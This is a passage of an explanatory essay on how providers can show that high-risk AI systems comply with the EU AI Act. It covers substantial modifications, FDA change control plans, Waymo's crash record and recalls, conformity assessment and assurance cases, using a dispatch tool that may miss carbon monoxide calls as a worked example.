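Before releasing a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets the legal requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires another assessment after a "substantial modification". CERRE explains that this is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

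The provider of the dispatch tool carries out both assessments itself, because Article 43 requires an outside body for only some kinds of high-risk system. The provider therefore decides whether an update is substantial and then whether the updated tool complies, although an authority can challenge the provider later.

Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider set them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. This exception doesn't mention models that developers retrain and release as new versions, but the general definition of a substantial change excludes planned changes. A provider that plans quarterly retraining can therefore argue that it needs no new assessment, as long as the results stay within the limits it assessed.

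CERRE lists cases that remain uncertain, such as an employer lowering the cut-off for job applicants through the vendor's own settings, or a vendor replacing the underlying language model with a newer version. It recommends that the Commission publish criteria and examples of changes that do and don't count. It also notes that providers can choose a broader first assessment so that it covers more later changes. CERRE received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in easy updates, though the paper describes its conclusions as independent.

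A broad plan is reasonable only if the provider has evidence for everything it covers. A plan that says only "We will retrain the model when necessary" gives an assessor nothing to check. The EU's general guide to product rules, which CERRE cites, says that a provider need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. This rule works for a machine with separate parts, but retraining a neural network can change its output on any call, so the provider would struggle to show that carbon monoxide calls are unaffected.

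If the dispatch centre makes a substantial modification itself, it becomes the provider of the modified tool. The 2026 amendment specifies what the original provider must then supply, including known limitations and failure modes, and adds fines for failing to cooperate. It didn't change the definition of a substantial modification or the exception for systems that learn.

The exemption for tools already on the market ends when their design changes significantly, which may discourage some improvements. A provider that discovers the carbon monoxide problem might prefer a small patch to a better redesign, because the redesign would bring the whole tool under the Act.

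### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a more detailed procedure for medical devices. Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in December 2022. The FDA explains them in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024). A plan has three parts:

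- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with the results it must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including the combined effect of several changes.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and releases only versions that pass the tests.

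This resembles the European exception, but the FDA examines the plan before the manufacturer can use it, whereas the dispatch tool's provider would approve its own plan. A European provider could still adopt the FDA's three parts voluntarily. The dispatch tool's plan might allow retraining on new calls but not a change of speech recogniser. It might also require at least 98% overall sensitivity and no new misses among the stored carbon monoxide recordings.

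The plan must also specify how often the provider may update the tool. With quarterly updates, each test would have only about five new carbon monoxide calls, and a version that misses 20% of such calls would catch all five about a third of the time. With yearly updates, each test would have 20 new calls, and the same version would catch them all only about 1% of the time. But the centre might then have to wait up to a year for a correction when callers or their illnesses change.

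## What robotaxis show about rare cases

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provides perhaps the best public evidence of how an AI system performs in use. Its robotaxis carry passengers in American cities with nobody at the wheel, and it must report their crashes to the government. The robotaxis have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but they have also illegally passed stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes. Both problems continued after Waymo released software to correct them.

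### The crash figures

In June, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. They had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The latest edition of Waymo's safety hub, the web page where it publishes these comparisons, covers 271.3 million miles to the end of June:

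| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The 95% figure depends on very few crashes. Waymo had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark, which implies about three crashes compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Allowing for chance in a count of three, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. The count may also rise, because Waymo sets a crash aside as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

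To build the benchmark, Waymo combines police crash records with estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. If Waymo did two thirds of its driving in a district with six crashes per million miles and the rest in one with three, the benchmark would be five crashes per million miles.

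Waymo must report even minor crashes, but an estimated 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to police. Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to compensate. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably make human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

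In the March edition of the hub, Waymo acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't account for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Its cars also sometimes drive empty, so fewer people could be injured in a crash. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

### What critics say

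Quartz reports complaints that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and that much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. An outside study has since partly answered the second complaint. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The institute also said that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

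Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives crash rates that were 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two studies count different crashes, and Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the 35% may partly reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

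The title of the Streetsblog USA article indicates that the site also considers average human driving too low a standard. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Comparing robotaxis with sober, attentive drivers would set a higher standard, but Waymo says nobody has good data on how many miles such drivers cover.

A more serious limitation for judging consistent performance is that the hub mostly combines results from every software version since driverless service began. A new version could be worse than the last without visibly changing the total. Waymo says it assesses each version separately before release and uses the hub to check the results afterwards.

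### Fatal crashes

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. It includes them in its serious-injury category, so at most about three of the crashes it has classified were fatal.

RAND's mileage estimate used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, at which human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have no deaths over that distance about 5% of the time, and at most one about 20% of the time. A record with no deaths would therefore barely be enough evidence of a lower rate, and a record with one death would not be enough. The comparison is rough because the American average includes freeways and rural roads.

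Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Together with the serious-injury figures, these results make it likely that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, but the size of the reduction is still unknown.

### The school-bus violations

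American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how the company's cars came to break this rule.

Waymo's cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo had installed the release widely by mid-September.

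On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it near students getting off. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October after finding a media report of this single incident. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened before. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one of the Austin cases, the car drove on while a student was crossing the street.

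Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. The company installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and said the change had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. A software recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, so no car had to go to a garage. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and knew of no collisions.

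The violations continued, and by January 2026 Austin had documented 23 (Education Week, 2026). *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2026), a preliminary report, describes a January incident with a different immediate cause. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles while it was loading. A test of the driving software alone could not have revealed this failure, because the remote worker made the error.

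On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the correction was adequate. According to the regulator's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The regulator kept the total confidential. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. The query can lead to a demand for another recall, but it is not a finding that the correction failed.

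### Violations without a failure rate

The correction may have helped even if most of the incidents happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction, and almost a year has passed since. The fleet's weekly mileage also roughly doubled between October 2025 and June 2026. If there had been 10 violations in the first two months and 20 in the next ten, two thirds would have come after the correction, but the monthly number would have fallen from five to two.

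To calculate a failure rate, we would need to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus. Austin's 19 violations would be 1.9% of 1,000 encounters but 0.019% of 100,000. The recall report doesn't give the number of encounters, although Waymo could probably estimate it from its cars' sensor records.

Waymo's statement about citations also omits how many stopped buses its cars met. If they had met 300 since March without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1% by the 3/n rule. If they had met 3,000, it would be about 0.1%. Schools also close for the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it.

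Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall. The comparison is reasonable, but it also requires knowing how often Waymo's cars pass them.

Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers overall and still have a persistent problem with school buses, so none of this contradicts the crash figures. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not add to the crash count. Even if one of these cars had seriously injured a child, Waymo would have had four serious-injury crashes instead of three, and its reduction would have fallen from 95% to 93%.

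### Closed freeway lanes

The hub's comparison excludes freeways, so it provides no evidence about Waymo's other recurring problem, cars entering freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, five on the same day, in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction.

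Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It found that the software had failed to recognise construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It began installing an update on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

The cars then entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November and three times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The next day, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from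 the closed-lane incidents.

At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy. Keeping the cars off freeways works as a fallback because they can still use other roads.

The seven Bay Area events are probably not independent, because the cars ran the same software. Unlike a human driver's misjudgement, a software fault can affect thousands of cars at once.

Waymo has had to correct other unusual failures after release. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a May recall of cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. Another recall in November concerned police directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

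### Testing the correction

A good crash record can't show that a correction for school buses works, so the correction needs its own test. Waymo reported "successful validation" before it installed the update in November 2025, but the recall report doesn't describe the test or its pass mark.

Replaying the recorded violations would be a sensible start, but the cars also need to handle situations that differ from those recordings. Testers could stage encounters on a closed track, with the bus ahead, in the opposite lanes or across a side street as in Atlanta. The tests should include the remote workers and vary what they can see. For closed lanes, testers could vary the signs, cone spacing and other nearby hazards.

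Waymo would then need to count encounters with stopped school buses in traffic. If one encounter in 500 ended in a violation before the correction, about 1,500 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the new version has a lower violation rate. A large fleet might have that many encounters fairly quickly, whereas the dispatch centre would need 75 years to receive 1,500 carbon monoxide calls. But testing in traffic exposes children to any remaining fault. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while students were travelling to and from school, which would have reduced that risk.

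### Systems whose errors leave no trace

Waymo filed its recalls under American vehicle-safety law, and California's motor vehicle department banned it from the state's freeways. These cases therefore do not show what a European authority would accept as "appropriate" accuracy or "consistent" performance under the AI Act.

The evidence is also unusually good, because cameras on Austin's school buses recorded the violations independently of Waymo and traffic law defines what the cars should have done. By contrast, if a hiring tool wrongly rejects someone returning to work after caring for a relative, there is no independent record of the mistake. The applicant sees only a rejection, and the employer never learns how well that person would have done the job. No records comparable to police crash records show how often human recruiters make the same mistake.

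A year without complaints about a hiring tool is therefore much weaker evidence than a year without citations for passing school buses. The provider has to look for errors itself, for example by having experienced recruiters review a sample of rejected applicants without seeing the tool's scores. The dispatch centre falls between these two cases because it can trace some of its tool's misses through hospital records.

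## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

Before the dispatch tool goes on sale, its provider alone decides whether the evidence meets the legal requirements. Providers of some other high-risk systems need approval from an outside body, and public authorities can examine any high-risk system after it goes on sale. Whoever decides about the dispatch tool has strong evidence on common emergencies but very little on the twenty carbon monoxide calls.

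### Who decides and what they see

Article 43, in the European Commission's edition, requires providers to assess their own systems in every area of Annex III except biometrics. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out the steps. The provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design and development process matches that documentation. The provider has access to all the evidence, including test results it left out of the file, but it also wants to sell the tool. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other areas, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough assessors.

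Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or specifications issued by the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess systems. If the delayed standards are still missing when the requirements begin to apply, and the Commission has issued no specifications, every biometric provider will need a notified body. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the public supervisor does the assessment instead.

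Manufacturers of regulated products follow the assessment procedure in the law that covers their product. Under the European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendment, a high-risk AI component does not by itself require them to choose an outside assessment. But where product law lets manufacturers avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards, they can do so only if they have also followed standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

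Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can demand more tests, and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. For example, if an assessor of a face-matching system found few people over 80 in the test images, they could insist on another test. The notified body gets access to the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have failed. Formal verification and examining neurons both require those parameters, so the notified body may have to wait a long time before it can use either method.

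Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce the Act, can demand documentation after release, according to the European Commission's *Article 74*. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if tests and audits based on the provider's material have proved insufficient, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article. For the dispatch tool, an authority may have no reason to request the file until someone has died, and it may be the first outsider to read it.

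### Documents and behaviour

The technical documentation must demonstrate that the system meets the requirements. A complete file can still contain little evidence about how the system behaves, as the mapping of legal duties to checks by Buscemi and colleagues illustrates. Of its 66 checks, 53 are controls and only 13 are tests of behaviour:

| Group of requirements | Checks | Tests among them |
|---|---|---|
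| Human agency and oversight | 7 | 0 |
| Technical robustness and safety, including accuracy | 7 | 5 |
| Transparency | 8 | 2 |
| The other eight groups | 44 | 6 |

Some of these tests, like the check on edge cases described earlier, set no pass mark. One checks only whether anyone has tried to attack the system, and another only whether the provider has applied fairness metrics across protected groups. The calibration check goes further by testing whether the system's confidence scores match its performance.

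Buscemi and colleagues applied the mapping to software that the Swedish lorry maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks inside vehicles. For the check on the data's origin, the provider would record known limitations, such as "limited coverage of rare timing attacks". A provider can pass this check by documenting the gap. The record helps a buyer, but it doesn't show how many of those attacks the software misses. The dispatch tool's provider could likewise pass by writing that its archive contains few carbon monoxide calls.

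Controls are still necessary. Without version records, for instance, nobody can show that the tool in the dispatch centre is the one that passed the tests.

### Building an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that uses evidence to support a claim about a system, such as that it is acceptably safe. Engineers in the nuclear industry already use assurance cases. The Act doesn't require them, but they are a good way to write documentation that has to show that a claim is true.

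The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues consist of claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. A claim like "the tool is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so whoever uses the template makes it more precise and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support or refute each one. A claim asserted without justification is an assumption.

Here is a sketch for the carbon monoxide calls, with invented results:

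| Step | Support | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Adequately safe" means that at least 90% of poisoned callers get an ambulance at once | A recorded decision by clinicians | That 90% is acceptable |
| 2. The tool marks at least 95% of their calls as urgent | 59 unused recordings from 30 centres, with no miss | That callers who never get a diagnosis sound like those in the recordings |
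| 3. Call-takers act at once on at least 97% of these marks | Logs of all calls marked as urgent | That they act as readily when a caller seems to have flu |
| 4. At least 92% of poisoned callers get an ambulance at once | 0.95 × 0.97 | Nothing beyond steps 2 and 3 |
| 5. The centre uses the version that passed the test | Version records and daily replays of stored calls | Very little |
| 6. The result will last until the next review | A running score of missed poisonings | That the centre learns of enough poisonings to notice a decline |

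The calculation in step 4 is correct, but the conclusion depends on assumptions that can't be checked by calculation. If call-takers act on only 90% of urgent marks when a caller seems to have flu, the result falls to about 86% and the claim fails. The provider could measure this rate instead of assuming it, by playing such calls to call-takers with a correct "urgent" mark on the screen.

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reason to doubt a claim, which they call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as new recordings that the tool misses. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, for example if all 59 recordings came from severely ill callers. An author who wants the tool approved may overlook both, so a good reviewer tries to write the case against approval.

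Combining the doubts into one figure is difficult. If an assessor is 95% sure of step 2 on statistical grounds but sees a 10% chance that the recordings are unrepresentative, confidence in that step could be as low as 85%. Bloomfield and colleagues call such calculations "very much a research topic". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied one of the most developed methods, Assurance 2.0, to an argument about the misuse of advanced AI for cyberattacks. According to the paper, the method should help with comparisons even if it can't give an absolute probability that the main claim is true. The paper also cites a study of 19 practitioners in which no more than two named this method as a way to gain confidence. An assessor should therefore be suspicious of a single percentage for the whole case and will find the list of assumptions more useful.

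*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the ExamAI project, proposes modular assurance cases, in which a manufacturer builds on its suppliers' cases. For example, the speech recogniser's supplier might claim 95% accuracy on clear telephone lines, and the dispatch tool's provider would then have to show that the centre's lines are clear enough. The paper also suggests arguing separately that the list of assumptions is complete. For edge cases, the provider could use the estimate of undiscovered failures from comparing two search methods, though that estimate has its own assumptions.

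### Whether any system can meet the requirements

Read strictly, Article 15 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, with no exception for people whose condition is rare. These people may need the protection most, because call-takers are also likely to mistake their poisoning for flu. But no provider can show that its tool is consistent on every edge case, because no list of edge cases is ever complete and nobody can write the mathematical definition that a proof would need. A provider that declares such consistency therefore can't know that the declaration is true.

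This seems too strict a reading of the law. Article 15 ties consistency to an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, not to every output, and Nolte and colleagues accept that some variation is unavoidable. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) notes that Article 8 requires systems to comply "taking into account their intended purpose". Article 8 also refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art. If no machine-learning system could comply, the requirements would amount to a ban, and lawmakers put their bans in a separate article.

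The main alternative is to read the Act as product-safety law, which accepts that useful products have some risk. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", to control those they can't eliminate, and to inform deployers. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article also covers only risks that design, development or adequate information can reasonably reduce, according to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

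According to the German engineering association VDE, the standard EN 18228 puts these measures in a fixed order, with safe design first and information for users last. If a rule in the software would catch most carbon monoxide calls, a provider following the standard could not rely on a warning in the instructions instead. VDE adds that a provider may not market a system whose residual risk is unacceptable.

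*Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects this with the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". In British safety law, that means reducing a risk until the burden of any further step would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit. In the dispatch centre, asking flagged callers whether anyone else at home is ill takes about 42 hours a year, which is clearly reasonable. The centre could reasonably refuse to send an ambulance to each of the 5,000 callers who report a headache and tiredness, because that would mean 250 ambulances for each poisoned caller.

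The product-safety reading fits the text best, and it protects rare cases because Article 9 requires the residual risk to be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall. Once a provider has identified carbon monoxide poisoning as a hazard, it can't rely on excellent results for heart attacks to show that this risk is acceptable.

Judging whether a risk is acceptable is difficult because someone has to estimate it first. If the tool has caught 20 carbon monoxide calls out of 20, its miss rate could still be 13.9%, or nearly three callers a year. The provider has to decide whether that rate is acceptable, and the Act sets no numerical limit. The provider cannot separately judge the risk from a hazard that nobody has identified.

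Some people therefore take the more restrictive position that if nobody can check how a system handles rare cases, nobody should use it for decisions where a rare failure can ruin or end a life. The people who bear the risk did not choose it, and in fields such as hiring they may never discover the error. Green reasons similarly in demanding that agencies reject an algorithm when the evidence for oversight is insufficient.

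A complete ban would leave the old practice in place, and its rare failures may be just as frequent and as poorly measured. Narrowing the use is often better. The dispatch tool's provider could define the intended purpose to exclude callers who report a headache and tiredness, so that the tool shows no mark for them. This would affect only 2.5% of calls, and it makes sense if call-takers handle those calls at least as well without the tool. But a provider can exclude only the hazards it knows about.

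Defenders of AI reply that human decision-makers would fail the same tests. In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics hold algorithms to a double standard. Nobody asks judges to describe how their brains work, and people's accounts of their own reasons are often unreliable. The philosopher Alex John London argued the same year that medicine should put accuracy before explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and they were justified because they had evidence that it did.

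Their arguments are persuasive against demands for perfect explanations, but they don't help a provider that lacks evidence of accuracy, and that evidence is missing for rare cases. The comparison with people also needs data. Suppose the tool catches all 20 carbon monoxide recordings and a call-taker working alone catches 16. If the two were equally good, their four disagreements would all favour the same one, whether tool or call-taker, one time in eight, so even this result could be luck.

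A machine's mistakes are also more worrying than a person's, because a tool with a blind spot gives every caller with the same description the same wrong mark. Forty call-takers have different experience, so a colleague may recognise what one of them misses. A provider should still always measure human performance on the same recordings, because that shows what callers would lose or gain if the centre did without the tool.

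### When the requirements conflict

Article 9 tells providers to consider how the requirements interact and to find "an appropriate balance" between them. They can't simply maximise each one.

An explanation that helps a call-taker interpret the tool's output can also make a wrong output more convincing, as citations seemed to do for the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment. The dispatch centre could show the highlighted words only for calls marked urgent, so that they don't reassure call-takers about calls marked not urgent. But call-takers would then lose an explanation that might have helped them notice a wrong mark. Only an experiment with call-takers can show which effect is larger.

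Oversight can also make results less consistent. In the invented audit, the night shift overrode far more marks than the day shift, so two callers with the same symptoms might get different responses. Ordering every call-taker to follow the tool would remove this variation, but oversight exists so that they can override the tool when it is wrong.

Corrections create a similar problem. Suppose the provider adds the rule that treats a headache as urgent when a second person at home is ill. The rule causes 20 unnecessary ambulance dispatches in an ordinary month and 400 in a month with a flu epidemic. The usual total is about 1,600 false alarms a month, so these are increases of about 1% and 25%. The tool has become safer for poisoned callers, but its number of false alarms is less steady. If "consistent" meant that outputs must never change, providers would have a reason to leave known faults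 alone. It is more sensible to declare minimum performance levels that every version must meet, including one for the rare calls.

Replacing a complex model with a simple one may reduce accuracy. In the earlier example, the readable scorecard missed 100 more emergencies a year than the neural network, including the carbon monoxide calls in the count. If the scorecard caught all twenty of those calls and the network caught none, a provider that chose the scorecard would help a small group but leave a larger one worse off, and should admit it. Where possible, the provider should keep the more accurate model and add a readable rule for the rare calls.

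### Trusting the system more than the model

That combination is a small example of the approach Bloomfield and Rushby recommend in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Traditional safety engineering requires an almost complete understanding of how critical components behave. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they want to trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler safeguards.

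A later position paper by Bloomfield and Rushby, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), contrasts "safe AI" with "safe use of AI". They think attempts to make a model itself trustworthy usually provide little credible assurance. Language models, for example, have "huge numbers of individually rare defects", and further training won't remove them all. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend treating the model as an untrusted black box, checking its output from outside while it runs, and using several layers of defence so that no single failure causes an accident. They also want regulators to encourage assurance cases for whole systems.

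In the dispatch tool, this would reduce how much the provider has to show about the model. Suppose the call-taker asks every caller with a headache whether anyone else at home is ill, and the software sends an ambulance if the answer is yes. If this check catches 70% of the poisoned callers whom the model misses, the model has to catch only two thirds of all poisoned callers for the whole system to catch 90%, because the system would miss 30% of the remaining third, which is 10% of the total. Eight recordings without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the model catches at least two thirds, compared with the 29 needed if it had to catch 90% alone.

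The provider then needs evidence for the 70%, which may be easier to obtain. That figure depends mainly on how often other people in the home are ill too, and hospitals can supply this information from poisonings where the tool wasn't used. But the callers the model misses may also be unusual in this respect. If many of them live alone and the check catches only 40%, the whole system reaches 80%.

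Guards also have limits, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. Some need AI themselves, because conventional software can't recognise a pedestrian or understand a caller. If the dispatch tool's guard relied on the same speech recogniser as the model, one garbled sentence could make both fail. A guard that relies instead on a box the call-taker ticks after asking the question avoids this.

For hiring, they suggest that a system can check for bias by running several instances on slightly different inputs. A recruitment tool could run the paired comparison of names on every CV it receives and refer the applicant to a recruiter whenever the results differ. This would catch some errors before they did harm, without anyone having to understand the model. It would not catch errors that affect both versions of a CV alike.

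The approach works best when people can name the hazard and build a simple check for it. For other hazards, callers still depend on the model and on call-takers who may know no more than it does, so the provider can't neglect the model. But a safety argument based on a question about other people in the home is easier to examine than one based on millions of parameters, and an assessor can test it without access to those parameters.
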